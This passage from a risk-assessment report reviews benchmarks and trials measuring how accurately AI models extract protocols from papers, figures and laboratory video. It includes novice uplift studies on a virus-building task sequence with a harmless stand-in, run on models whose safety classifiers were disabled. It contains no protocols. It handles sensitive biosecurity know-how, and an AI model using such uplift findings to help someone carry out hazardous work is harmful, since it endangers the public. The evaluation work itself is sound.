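Quotation checks did not catch every error. In one case the model quoted a sentence about a compound of silicon and sulphur but recorded the compound's value under pure silicon. The quotation was accurate and the number was in the paper, so the software accepted the entry, and Sharma found the error only by manual inspection.

Other failures began before the model read the relevant passage. Converting PDFs to text destroyed 6 settings that the expert could see in the original. For 9 of 69 papers, the software cut off the beginning of the prompt without warning because the document was too long. Even a passage that survives intact can be ambiguous on its own. For example, an energy limit of "40 Ry" (rydbergs, a unit of energy) refers to different settings in different simulation programs, and a paper may name its program several pages earlier.

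### Accurate quotation, unreliable judgement

Newer models are much better at copying what a paper contains. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three tools the same 102 articles, which researchers had already classified by hand, and asked each tool to fill in a 17-column database with a supporting quotation for every article. All the articles mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The tools were Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and NotebookLM with Gemini 3.5, which are the newest models in any of the studies described here.

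All 100 of Codex's quotations and all 101 of Claude's appeared word for word in the articles. NotebookLM got 94 of 101 right and changed the wording of the other seven. It also gave the wrong page for more than half of its accurate quotations.

The tools did much worse at judging how an article used the term. In 18 articles the Spanish plume was a substantial part of the argument, and all three tools classified them correctly. The other 84 only mentioned it in passing, but Codex classified 79% of these as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Claude 40%. For Codex and NotebookLM, agreement with the human classification was little better than chance.

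The tools also disagreed on a plain factual question, whether an article described a trough of low pressure ahead of a weather front. The human database listed seven articles that did. Codex found one of the seven and reported no others. NotebookLM found six but also reported the trough in 33 articles where the database did not. Claude found four and reported ten others. Some of these extra reports could reflect gaps in the database, which Al Kalbani and colleagues treated as correct throughout, and the line between a passing mention and a substantial one is partly a matter of opinion. But differences over definitions can't easily explain why NotebookLM reported the trough in 39 articles and Codex in only one.

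Meteorology differs greatly from laboratory work, but methods sections call for the same sort of judgement. They include steps that were tried and abandoned, conditions used only for comparison, and techniques from other people's papers. A model might quote such a passage perfectly and still mistake it for part of the final procedure. None of these studies directly tests for this mistake, so it is too early to assume that the Spanish plume error rates carry over or that accurate quotation has solved the problem.

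The models were given the articles for this part of the test. Finding the articles was harder. Without a university login, the best of five tools found 42 of the 102. With access to the library's subscriptions, Codex found 82 and Claude Code 79, so paywalls and blocked websites accounted for much of the difference. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, the calcium-binding study, also found that models searching on their own missed references or invented them. But once the models had the articles and simple instructions, they wrote their own extraction prompts, which worked almost as well as prompts written by experts.

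### Biology: comprehension, order and generation

*BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), the largest test for biology, uses 26,933 texts that were already written as protocols. They come from six sources, including *Nature Protocols* and the sharing site Protocols.io, and were turned into 556,171 exercises of five kinds. Models had to answer questions about a protocol, put its steps in order, detect errors, generate a complete protocol, and explain their reasoning on the error and generation tasks. The main test covered ten general-purpose models, with about 1,000 exercises for each task.

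| Task | Measure | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Correct multiple-choice answers | 70.27% |
| Step ordering | Whole sequence correct | 51.80% |
| Error detection | Correct verdicts | 64.83% |
| Generation | Reference steps recovered | 42.80% |

The fall from 70% to 43% is real, but the rows use different measures. A multiple-choice question offers the right answer among the options, whereas an ordering exercise fails if a single step is out of place. Liu and colleagues therefore also used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of steps. For *n* steps there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and

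tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

If a model swaps two neighbouring steps in a ten-step protocol, 44 of the 45 pairs are still in the right order and tau is 0.96, but the sequence as a whole counts as wrong. The best model's tau was 0.81, meaning about 90% of pairs were in the right order. Models usually got the general order right but misplaced some steps, and they did worse on long protocols than on short ones. Some answers also left out steps or added extra ones.

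In the generation task, Liu and colleagues gave the models key information from the source and asked for a full protocol, so the models had to organise and connect material more than invent it. Every model omitted more than half of the reference steps, and only 20 to 32% of the steps they wrote matched one in the reference. A separate language model judged matches by similarity of meaning, with a cut-off of 0.7, so a model that merged two short steps into one sentence could lose credit for both. The true results may therefore be somewhat better than the reported ones.

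Models also had trouble detecting errors. GPT-4 Turbo was right in 80% of the cases where it reported an error, but it noticed only 16% of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, the best model overall on this task, gave the correct verdict 68.5% of the time when it also had to explain its answer. Its explanations scored only 0.39 for matching the actual error, so many of its correct verdicts were made for the wrong reason. A model asked to repair a faulty protocol might therefore flag the right step but change the wrong thing.

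When Liu and colleagues let a model search their collection of protocols, its correct answers rose from about 70% to 85%, and the share of steps it recovered rose from 43% to 62%. The exercises came from the same collection, so the search may sometimes have returned the very protocol in question. On 108 protocol questions from another benchmark, the score rose only from 60% to 64%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, from spring 2025, was also the newest model in the test. The study includes none of the models that scored well on the alloy papers or the weather articles, so its percentages describe an earlier generation of models, though its ranking of the tasks may stay accurate longer.

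*BioProBench* also bypasses the main difficulty of extraction, because its protocols were already written as numbered instructions. Liu and colleagues could separate the steps with simple rules based on indentation and symbols, but research articles lack this formatting. To measure extraction from biology papers directly, experts would have to write out the complete protocol from each methods section and compare the model's version with their own. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this for whole protocols, though several come close.

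The closest study to a test of procedure extraction is *Assessing the performance of multimodal large language models in experimental information extraction*, which covers papers about proteins and other molecules that separate into droplets. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract experimental conditions from figures combined with text, including methods sections and captions, and scored the output by F1 against labelled data. The model had to extract the conditions and whether droplets formed, but not the sequence of steps that produced the sample. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* makes the more suitable comparison, between models and experts. Three experts read each paper on microbes and cancer without seeing the output of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task was to extract and judge evidence, so the parity in the title does not extend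 to procedures.

Other work in biology is less relevant to protocol extraction. *Empowering biological knowledgebases*, a review of how curators use AI to build databases, describes data extraction with LLMs as "still emerging". Several databases have reported promising results with AI agents that make a first pass through the literature, but the review found no formal case studies. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026), a bioengineering benchmark, includes 218 literature tasks, but in each one the model writes an abstract for a paper whose abstract is hidden, and a good abstract leaves out nearly everything a protocol needs.

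The alloy test is therefore the best available evidence of how accurately models extract procedures from biology papers. It probably overstates their accuracy, because a biology paper's detailed methods may be in supplementary files, which no model in the alloy test had to open.

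## How accurately models read figures, tables and laboratory video

Chemists usually draw molecules instead of naming them, and to save space they print details shared by a series of experiments only once. Trained readers can handle both practices, but together they make figures much harder than paragraphs for models to read.

Suppose the top of a figure shows a template reaction, in which an acid with a placeholder, R, reacts with ethanol to give an ester. Below it are drawings of the esters produced. The fourth is ethyl acetate, and a footnote gives its reaction time as 48 hours instead of 24. The figure doesn't show the acid used to make it. To record the experiment, a model has to recognise ethyl acetate from its drawing, compare it with the template to find that R is a methyl group, and substitute methyl for R in the acid to get acetic acid. It then takes the ethanol and most of the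 conditions from the template, but the reaction time from the footnote.

*RxnMiner* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a reaction removes part of the starting molecule, a model can't work backwards from the product to identify that part and must find it elsewhere in the figure.

The model must also write each molecule exactly, usually in SMILES, a line of characters that lists the atoms and how they connect. CCO and COC contain the same atoms, but CCO is ethanol and COC is dimethyl ether, a gas at room temperature. A reader can usually understand a misspelled word in a methods section, but a small error in a SMILES string often gives a different compound.

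### RxnExBench: nine models and three chemists

RxnExBench, an October 2026 benchmark by Sun and colleagues, tests how accurately models extract chemical reactions from figures. It uses 266 figures containing 3,565 reactions. The reaction conditions vary in 176 of the figures, and the starting materials vary in the other 90. Nine general-purpose models received each figure as an image and had to return every reaction in it as a structured record. Each record had to match the answer key exactly under three increasingly strict criteria.

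| Criterion | What must match | Best model (F1) | Trained chemists (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | Reactants, products and reagents | 23.16% (GPT-5.5) | 91.33% |
| Middle | The same, plus catalyst and solvent | 9.57% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 85.27% |
| Strictest | Ten fields, including time, temperature, pressure and pH | 8.86% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 81.66% |

On the loosest criterion, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored just under 20%, close behind GPT-5.5. The other six models scored below 6%, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.52%.

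Most of the drop in accuracy came between the loosest and the middle criterion. The appendix indicates that the middle criterion adds amounts, yields, the catalyst and the solvent. Adding time, temperature and the remaining fields under the strictest criterion lowered accuracy much less. About 93% of the reactions that Gemini 3.1 Pro got right under the middle criterion also passed the strictest one, as did about three quarters of GPT-5.5's. So when a model had the substances right, it usually had the printed conditions right too.

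The human scores come from three chemists who had not worked on the answer key. They followed the same instructions as the models on a sample of figures from all three of the benchmark's difficulty levels. Their overall scores are averages across the levels, weighted by the number of reactions at each level in the full benchmark, so a sample with too many easy figures can't explain the gap. Under the loosest criterion, the chemists scored 98.98% on the easiest figures, against 40.42% for the best model, and 87.68% on the hardest, against 16.91%. Sun and colleagues attribute the chemists' lost points to ambiguity in the literature, such as abbreviations and footnotes that can reasonably be read in more than one way.

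### Misread molecules and misread layouts

Sun and colleagues sorted the errors into three overlapping types: wrong molecular structures, missing fields, and wrong content in other fields. Wrong structures were involved in 75.51% of errors across all models and in 84.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's faulty reactions. In 27.5% of Claude's faulty reactions, a wrong structure was the only error. Llama 4 Maverick more often omitted information, largely because it failed to identify complete reactions.

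Models also miscounted reactions. They generally returned the right number when each row or drawn product stood for one reaction. On figures where some rows contained several reactions, even the best model's count matched the answer key only 60% of the time. Most models returned too few reactions, which a user would notice only by counting the rows.

Sun and colleagues repeated the test but gave the models the correct SMILES string for every molecule drawn in the figure, to separate the reading of drawings from the rest of the task. The models still had to match molecules to reactions, work out any molecules that were not drawn, and apply the footnotes. The best score rose to only 42.67% on the loosest criterion and 15.88% on the strictest. A variant that marked the molecules with numbered boxes brought the best score on the loosest criterion to 46.02%.

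Perfect reading of the drawings closed about 20 points of the 68-point gap between GPT-5.5 and the chemists. Although three quarters of the errors involved structures, many faulty reactions also had other mistakes, which remained after the structures were corrected. A model that reads every drawing correctly can also get a starting material wrong if it isn't drawn. The size of the gain is uncertain because Sun and colleagues describe the figures in this test as a subset of the benchmark, yet the baseline scores are identical to those for the full set.

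Some of the weakest models gained the most. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 2.52% to 30.04%, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rose from 0.09% to 25.25%. They scored near zero mainly because they couldn't write molecules exactly, so those scores are poor evidence that they can't follow a figure at all.

RxnExBench has limits that matter for a risk assessment. Its exact-match scoring marks a whole reaction wrong if one reagent is wrong. Sun and colleagues chose figures partly because they required a lot of reasoning, so the average journal figure is probably easier. The main test covers general models working without chemistry software, all released by mid-2026. Sun and colleagues describe the results as a snapshot, not an upper bound on performance.

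Two other tests include newer models. Hu and colleagues gave five models 603 figures containing 8,547 reactions. Without tools, the models scored between 16% and 40%, and Kimi K3 scored highest. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2025, since revised with models from 2026) tested seven general models on 424 figures, and the best scored 27.8%. The scoring rules differ, so these results don't show whether models have improved since GPT-5.5. In all three tests, general models given only the image got most reactions wrong.

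### Two specialist systems with conflicting scores

MERMaid and ChemEAGLE, two systems built to extract reactions from chemistry papers, both did worse on RxnExBench than GPT-5.5 did with no chemistry software. On the loosest criterion, MERMaid scored 4.31% and ChemEAGLE scored 0.36%, but Chen and colleagues, who developed ChemEAGLE, report 82.2% for it on their own benchmark.

| System | RxnExBench | Hu and colleagues' benchmark | Chen and colleagues' benchmark |
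|---|---|---|---|
| ChemEAGLE | 0.36% | 25.0% | 82.2% |
| MERMaid | 4.31% | 6.0% | 10.3% (on 19 whole articles) |
| Best general model without tools | 23.16% | 40.0% | 27.8% |

The scores for MERMaid are at least consistent. Three teams, none of which developed it, found that it got few reactions completely right.

ChemEAGLE's scores are harder to reconcile. Judging by its RxnExBench score, it returned roughly 2,600 reactions, of which about 11 matched, so the software was running. A difference in format may be the cause. RxnExBench instructs models to copy abbreviations, such as a reagent's short name, as text, whereas ChemEAGLE converts names into structures. A scorer that compares text with text could then mark a correct reagent wrong, and therefore the whole reaction. Sun and colleagues do not describe how they ran the two systems, so this is a guess.

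The versions of ChemEAGLE may be different too. Sun and colleagues cite the 2025 paper, while the 82.2% comes from a later revision that uses a newer model. The scoring rules also differ. ChemEAGLE's own test requires every reactant and product to be right, but it checks a reagent or catalyst only if its structure is drawn in the figure, and it ignores time and temperature. RxnExBench counts every reagent, even on its loosest criterion.

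The choice of figures probably matters as well. About a quarter of the figures in the benchmark by Hu and colleagues come from ChemEAGLE's own collection. If ChemEAGLE scored 82% on those, they would contribute about 20 points of its 25% overall score, and it would have averaged only about 7% on the rest. It might instead have scored lower on those figures and higher on the rest. Either way, 82.2% is not a safe estimate of how it would do on a new collection. Part of the difference between 82.2% and 25% may come from stereochemistry, the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space. Hu and colleagues require it to be correct, and without that requirement ChemEAGLE's score rises from 25% to 35%.

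Hu and colleagues also have an interest in promoting their own system, which scored up to 71.0% on their benchmark, well ahead of ChemEAGLE. Each of the two teams therefore reports the highest score for its own system, on figures it assembled and under rules it wrote. An independent comparison on new figures would be stronger evidence than more self-reported scores.

According to both papers, however, the right software can raise scores a great deal. In Hu and colleagues' test, the system that scored 71.0% was built on a model that scored 21.0% on its own. In Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5 scored 47.7% with access to ChemEAGLE's tools. An evaluator who tested only the model without such software would therefore underestimate what a well-equipped user can extract.

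ChemEAGLE also estimates how likely each reaction is to be correct. In tests with three different models, it rated 62 to 65% of the reactions in its output as high-confidence, and 96 to 97% of those were correct. This partly solves the problem of telling good records from bad ones. The estimate is less reliable when the software misreads a drawing as a different but chemically valid molecule, which was the most common remaining error. About one in seven misread structures received a high-confidence score.

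Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of such errors by training software on two sets of extracted data to rank reaction conditions. In one set, 98.1% of table rows were fully correct, compared with only 19.7% in the other. The software ranked conditions about equally well with either set when it ignored the role of each substance. The less accurate set gave much worse results for predicting the product of a reaction, where exact structures matter. Repeating a single reaction is more like predicting a product, since a wrong molecule means a different experiment.

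### Reading values from charts

Models can do much better when the task is narrower. In *Beyond Text and Tables*, Roy, Grisan and colleagues (2026) added figure reading to ComProScanner, a program that collects materials data from papers. They tested it on 50 articles about piezoelectric ceramics, which produce an electric charge under pressure. The program had to match each ceramic's composition with one property, the amount of charge it produces for a given force. The scores cover 48 articles because two yielded no usable data.

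| Model | Normalised F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.71 |

The best of the four models was also the cheapest, so price is a poor guide to how well a model reads charts. Roy and colleagues tested only models costing less than $1.50 per million input tokens, to keep large databases affordable.

The scores of 0.97 and 23% aren't directly comparable, because the task that scored 0.97 had no molecules to draw and no reaction conditions to collect. Values also counted as correct if they were within 0.5, 1 or 2 units of the answer key, depending on their size, which is reasonable for numbers read off an axis. The program could also use the text of the articles to work out compositions, so the score doesn't measure chart reading alone. Roy and colleagues warn that their filter, which selects figures by keywords in the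 captions, may have missed some relevant ones.

Models still have difficulty with crowded charts. *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI* (D'Souza, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on real scatter plots from materials science, in which advanced models could identify axes, legends and overall trends but omitted or invented data points where markers overlapped. An invented point is hard to catch because it usually follows the trend of nearby points.

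For protocol extraction, the chart results matter mainly when authors plot an outcome against a condition, such as the hardness of an alloy against its annealing temperature. A model that reads the curve correctly can find the best temperature even if the text never gives it. But such a chart usually contains only one or two of the values a protocol needs.

### Laboratory video

Video can show details missing from a methods section, such as how someone holds a tool or what a mixture looks like when it is ready. *ExpVid* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 390 videos from the *Journal of Visualized Experiments*, a peer-reviewed journal that publishes filmed experiments with accompanying papers. The videos cover 13 disciplines, and the benchmark has 7,800 questions at three levels.

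At the first level, the model watches a clip of about eight seconds and must identify a tool, material, quantity or action from four options. At the second level, it watches a stage of the experiment, usually under a minute long, and must put steps in order, find a missing step or predict what comes next. At the third level, it watches the whole experiment, about eight minutes on average, and must fill in blanks about the findings and their significance.

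The models were good at recognising objects in broad terms. They had more trouble telling similar tools apart when something partly blocked the view, tracking quantities and changes in a material from step to step, and connecting the procedure to its scientific conclusions. Proprietary models did notably better than open-source ones, especially on the harder questions. The strongest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current models may do better.

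A protocol must specify quantities and changes of state, so these weaknesses would limit extraction from silent footage. But none of the ten tasks requires a model to write out a protocol. In the closest one, the model identifies which steps from a list appear in the clip, and in what order, which is easier than describing them without a list.

Xu and colleagues also wrote their questions to require the pictures, and avoided clues from the narration that would give away the answer. The questions are therefore a fair test of vision but a poor guide to what someone could extract from the same video in practice. The narration averages about 1,000 words and describes the procedure step by step, and each video comes with a written article. A model could extract most of the protocol from the narration and article, and use the pictures only to fill gaps.

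### How much harder are figures than text?

The best score for extracting processing steps from the text of alloy papers was 0.88, on *LitXBench*. The best score for extracting reactions from figures was 23%, on *RxnExBench*. These scores cannot be compared directly, because *LitXBench* gives credit for each correct item, while *RxnExBench* gives none unless the whole record is correct.

Two models took both tests without extra tools, which allows a rough correction. A reaction might have two reactants, one product and one reagent. If a model gets each item right 83% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four right in 0.83⁴, or 47%, of reactions. The table shows the same calculation for both models' scores on alloy text, next to their actual scores on the loosest RxnExBench criterion.

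| Model | Alloy text, item by item | Alloy text, converted to four-item records | Figures | Figures with correct structures supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 47% | 19% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86% | 55% | 3% | 30% |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the apparent gap between text and figures is about 64 points. Stricter scoring accounts for roughly 36 points and reading drawn molecules for another 17. The remaining 11 or so come from everything else, including combining templates, rows and footnotes. For Claude Opus 4.6, scoring accounts for a smaller share of the gap and reading drawn molecules for a larger share.

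These numbers are only illustrative. Errors tend to cluster, which would raise the converted text scores and make the real difference between text and figures larger. An annealing step in an alloy paper is also a different kind of item from a molecule in organic chemistry. Still, the corrected comparison is more plausible than the raw one. Figures are considerably harder than text for these models, but much of the gap in the raw scores comes from the all-or-nothing rule.

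*Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison by giving models the same information as text and as images. It used MaCBench, a benchmark first released in 2024. The four models tested did better with text in every task that had matched versions. Their performance at finding a peak in an X-ray diffraction pattern, which scientists use to identify crystals, was nearly 35% higher when the peak positions were given as text. The difference was only four percentage points when they calculated the volume of a crystal's repeating unit. The advantage of text therefore depended heavily on how much visual measurement the task required.

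Those models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. They averaged 0.53 at extracting compositions from tables. The best later models did this very well on the alloy papers when they received the tables as text. The older models matched a hand-drawn molecule to the right SMILES string 80% of the time when given options, but they did little better than chance at naming the relationship between two isomers, molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. Much newer systems still have trouble telling such molecules apart. Even the best system tested by Hu and colleagues improved from 71% to 78% when the scorer ignored differences in spatial arrangement.

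How far these results apply to a hazardous field depends on the kinds of figures in its papers. Drawn molecules cause much of the difficulty in synthetic chemistry, but most biology protocols don't depend on them, so RxnExBench is a poor guide to how well models would read a biology paper. The relevant figures there are more likely to be tables, charts or workflow diagrams, and no comparable benchmark measures how well models extract whole protocols from them.

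Many chemistry papers give the same information in a figure and in the experimental section. Chen and colleagues tested ChemEAGLE on 19 whole articles whose 2,149 reactions were already in a curated database. It recovered 55.5% of them from the figures alone and 70.9% when it also read the text. The text supplied names for molecules that the software had misread and reactions that no figure showed. A low score on figures is therefore weak evidence that a procedure is hard to extract, unless the procedure appears only in a figure.

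## Whether an accurately extracted protocol can be used

An extracted protocol can match the paper in every field and still fail in the laboratory, so someone has to carry it out to check whether it works. Nearly all the extraction scores from text and figures measure only fidelity, which a scorer checks by comparing the extracted record with the paper.

If a paper on an alloy omits the furnace's heating rate, a perfectly accurate record of the protocol will omit it too, and the metal may come out wrong. A record with an error may still work if the error is in a field that isn't critical.

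### How complete published methods are

The best evidence on whether published papers contain complete protocols comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team chose 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers and tried to write a full protocol for each from the paper and its supplementary files. They needed to ask the original researchers for clarification on every experiment.

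| Stage | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Selected | 193 |
| Described fully enough in the paper to write a protocol | 0 |
| Protocol written with help, peer-reviewed and published | 87 |
| Started in the laboratory | 76 |
| Needed no changes to the protocol | 25 |
| Completed | 50 |

Missing data, unavailable materials and rising costs all contributed to the fall from 193 to 87, so missing detail doesn't explain all of it. The team judged that about half of the experiments needed few or some clarifications, 31% needed a moderate amount, and 20% needed strong or extreme clarification. Even an experiment in the group that needed the least clarification lacked identifying information for its reagents and some instrument settings.

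The original researchers were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments. For 32%, they gave no useful help or never replied. One answered a request for details by saying the laboratory had used "a standard procedure", which leaves the same gap that readers of materials papers find.

For these papers, even a flawless extraction would have been incomplete. But zero out of 193 reflects a demanding standard. To test the original claims fairly, the team needed the same materials and methods wherever possible, while someone who only wants a procedure to work might accept substitutes. In one case the replicating laboratory filled the gaps with its own usual approach. The papers date from 2010 to 2012, and reporting may have improved since. The figure is also weak evidence about publications that exist to teach methods, such as *Nature Protocols*.

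By the later stages of the project, the team had detailed protocols that peer reviewers had approved. Even so, only 25 of the 76 experiments that professional laboratories started, about a third, needed no changes. In one of the others, the team followed the original timing but could not detect the signal it needed before giving a drug, and had to run a pilot study to find a timing that worked. In another, it never reached a required intermediate result, even with new materials and suggestions from the original authors, and eventually gave up.

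Completing an experiment did not guarantee the same result, and Errington and colleagues could not always tell why a protocol failed. The original result might have been wrong, the original authors might have left out something they didn't know was important, or the new laboratory might have departed from the protocol without noticing. Because some original results might have been wrong, the project is an imperfect guide to procedures that definitely work. A companion paper, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, notes that there is no single test for whether a replication has succeeded and applies seven.

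### Unwritten knowledge and practised skill

A protocol leaves out tacit knowledge. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, describes this as including muscle memory and sense memory, which laboratory workers acquire from mentors. A blacksmith uses this kind of knowledge to judge the temperature of steel by its colour. A colour chart helps an apprentice but doesn't replace practice.

People also use "tacit knowledge" more loosely for information that could be written down but usually isn't. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) points to the small decisions and troubleshooting steps that methods sections leave out. Many of these appear elsewhere, in manuals, online forums and videos. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, argue that changes in information and communications technology have helped to partly erode some aspects of tacit knowledge.

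A chatbot trained on manuals and forums may recall some of the information a paper leaves out. It can't give the user practice, but it might help them learn faster by explaining what went wrong.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Until recently, hands-on studies of AI assistance in biology laboratories involved ten people or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report a much larger randomized trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site ran the trial and, in its summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, calls it the largest and longest in-person trial in this field.

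The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without LLMs and 77 to use the internet with frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block some requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using LLMs, then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

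Together, the five tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. For each task, participants received a goal but no protocol. Nobody taught them to use the equipment, and they had to choose their materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The difference was not statistically significant. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of these differences was significant among all participants. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was significant (79.7% against 62.5%).

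The models also seemed to help people get further before they failed. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed each of 21 steps. Since so few people finished the hardest tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to LLMs multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

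The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. The need for tacit knowledge can therefore be a smaller obstacle than experts suppose, at least when novices have weeks to practise. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

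### What the null result rules out

A result that is not statistically significant can be compatible with a large effect. For the three core tasks, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true internet-only rate was 6.6%, the rate with models could have been anywhere from about 1.6% to about 17%.

The trial also had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have missed a tripling about a quarter of the time.

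The trial is much more informative about the absolute success rate. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, which by a standard calculation puts the true rate between about 1% and 13%. When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed that 40.4% of people with models would finish, against 18.8% without. Subject specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) expected 27% and 12%. The result rules out both predictions for the group with models. Mid-2025 chatbots did not enable a typical novice to complete the sequence in eight weeks, but they could still have doubled a small chance of success.

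The internet-only group also did worse than expected, so part of the forecasters' error was underestimating how hard the work is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk varied notably less once respondents knew the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Respondents also predicted that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, so they evidently thought laboratory success was only part of the risk.

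Success could be harder outside the trial, where people may lack the fully equipped laboratory and materials that participants had, and would have to combine into one project the tasks that participants practised separately. It could also be easier, because 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. He adds that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running.

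### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) dispute some commentators' view that the result proves tacit knowledge protects against misuse. They analysed chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the group with models, focusing on a planning step in which participants had to choose the right materials from a list for a harmless laboratory task. Participants could do this step entirely at a computer.

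The original analysis, which pointed to practical skill as the main obstacle, may have overstated its importance. It counted 56 participants who requested the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) completed the task. But many of the 56 had also requested several extra items and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people made their last attempt with both suitable materials and a suitable method. Since 12 of them succeeded, the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41%.

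The 29 may have been more capable than the others, in which case 41% would be too high for the whole group. Bad advice also explains only why some people with models failed. Researchers would have to repeat the trial to find out whether better advice would put people with models ahead of people using the internet alone. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that newer models could produce more uplift, because the 2026 models they examined no longer made several of the mistakes and handled poorly written prompts better.

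Better extraction would not necessarily have solved this problem, because the participants needed a model to analyse data the researchers had given them, which is a different skill from recovering a procedure from a paper. Still, the reanalysis weakens the claim that the written part of laboratory work is easy and that all the difficulty is in the manual work.

### A fourfold gain on written tasks

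The advantage was much larger on tasks done at a computer. Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI (an AI data company), SecureBio and several universities, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, worked on written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without LLMs. Another 47, who had scientific or technical training and programming experience, worked on coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without LLMs.

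Overall, accuracy rose from about 5% among novices with only the internet to over 17% among those with models, or roughly three and a half times. The odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The laboratory trial's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so comparing it with 4.16 slightly exaggerates the difference between the two results.

One of the eight sets came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Its questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment failed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the test to assess a new model. It notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

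| Group | Score on the Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Experts with the internet only | 22.2% |
| Novices with LLMs | 27.7% |

The scores are low partly because each question has between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every true one. The comparison with experts is also less impressive than it looks, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and novices had up to 90. However, the internet-only novices had the same extra time and scored only 5.1%.

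The test covers some of the troubleshooting knowledge that methods sections leave out. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists in 2025 on questions in their own specialities. A model that can answer such questions may be able to fill some of the gaps that a faithful extraction would leave. But whoever wrote the question has already chosen the relevant facts and listed the possible explanations, while a novice with a failed experiment has to notice the important signs and describe them to the model.

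Newer tests come closer to ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, because images chosen for papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. In *LabBench*, a benchmark separate from LABBench2, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real experimental projects and asked them to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions.

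Reilly and colleagues report that the agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints improved their choices, which suggests that the models had the knowledge but failed to apply it when needed. The benchmark is small, comes from the company's own preprint, and may penalise a sensible choice that the laboratory happened not to make. It also tests open-ended research, which demands more judgement than repeating a known procedure. Even so, the best models of September 2026 had trouble deciding what to do when a protocol didn't specify it.

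### Why the two studies disagree

| | Laboratory trial | Written and coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Time available | Up to 156 hours in total | Up to 13 hours per task |
| AI models | Frontier models of mid-2025 | Mostly frontier models of early to mid-2025 |
| Success | Physical samples that passed a test | Correct answers or working code |
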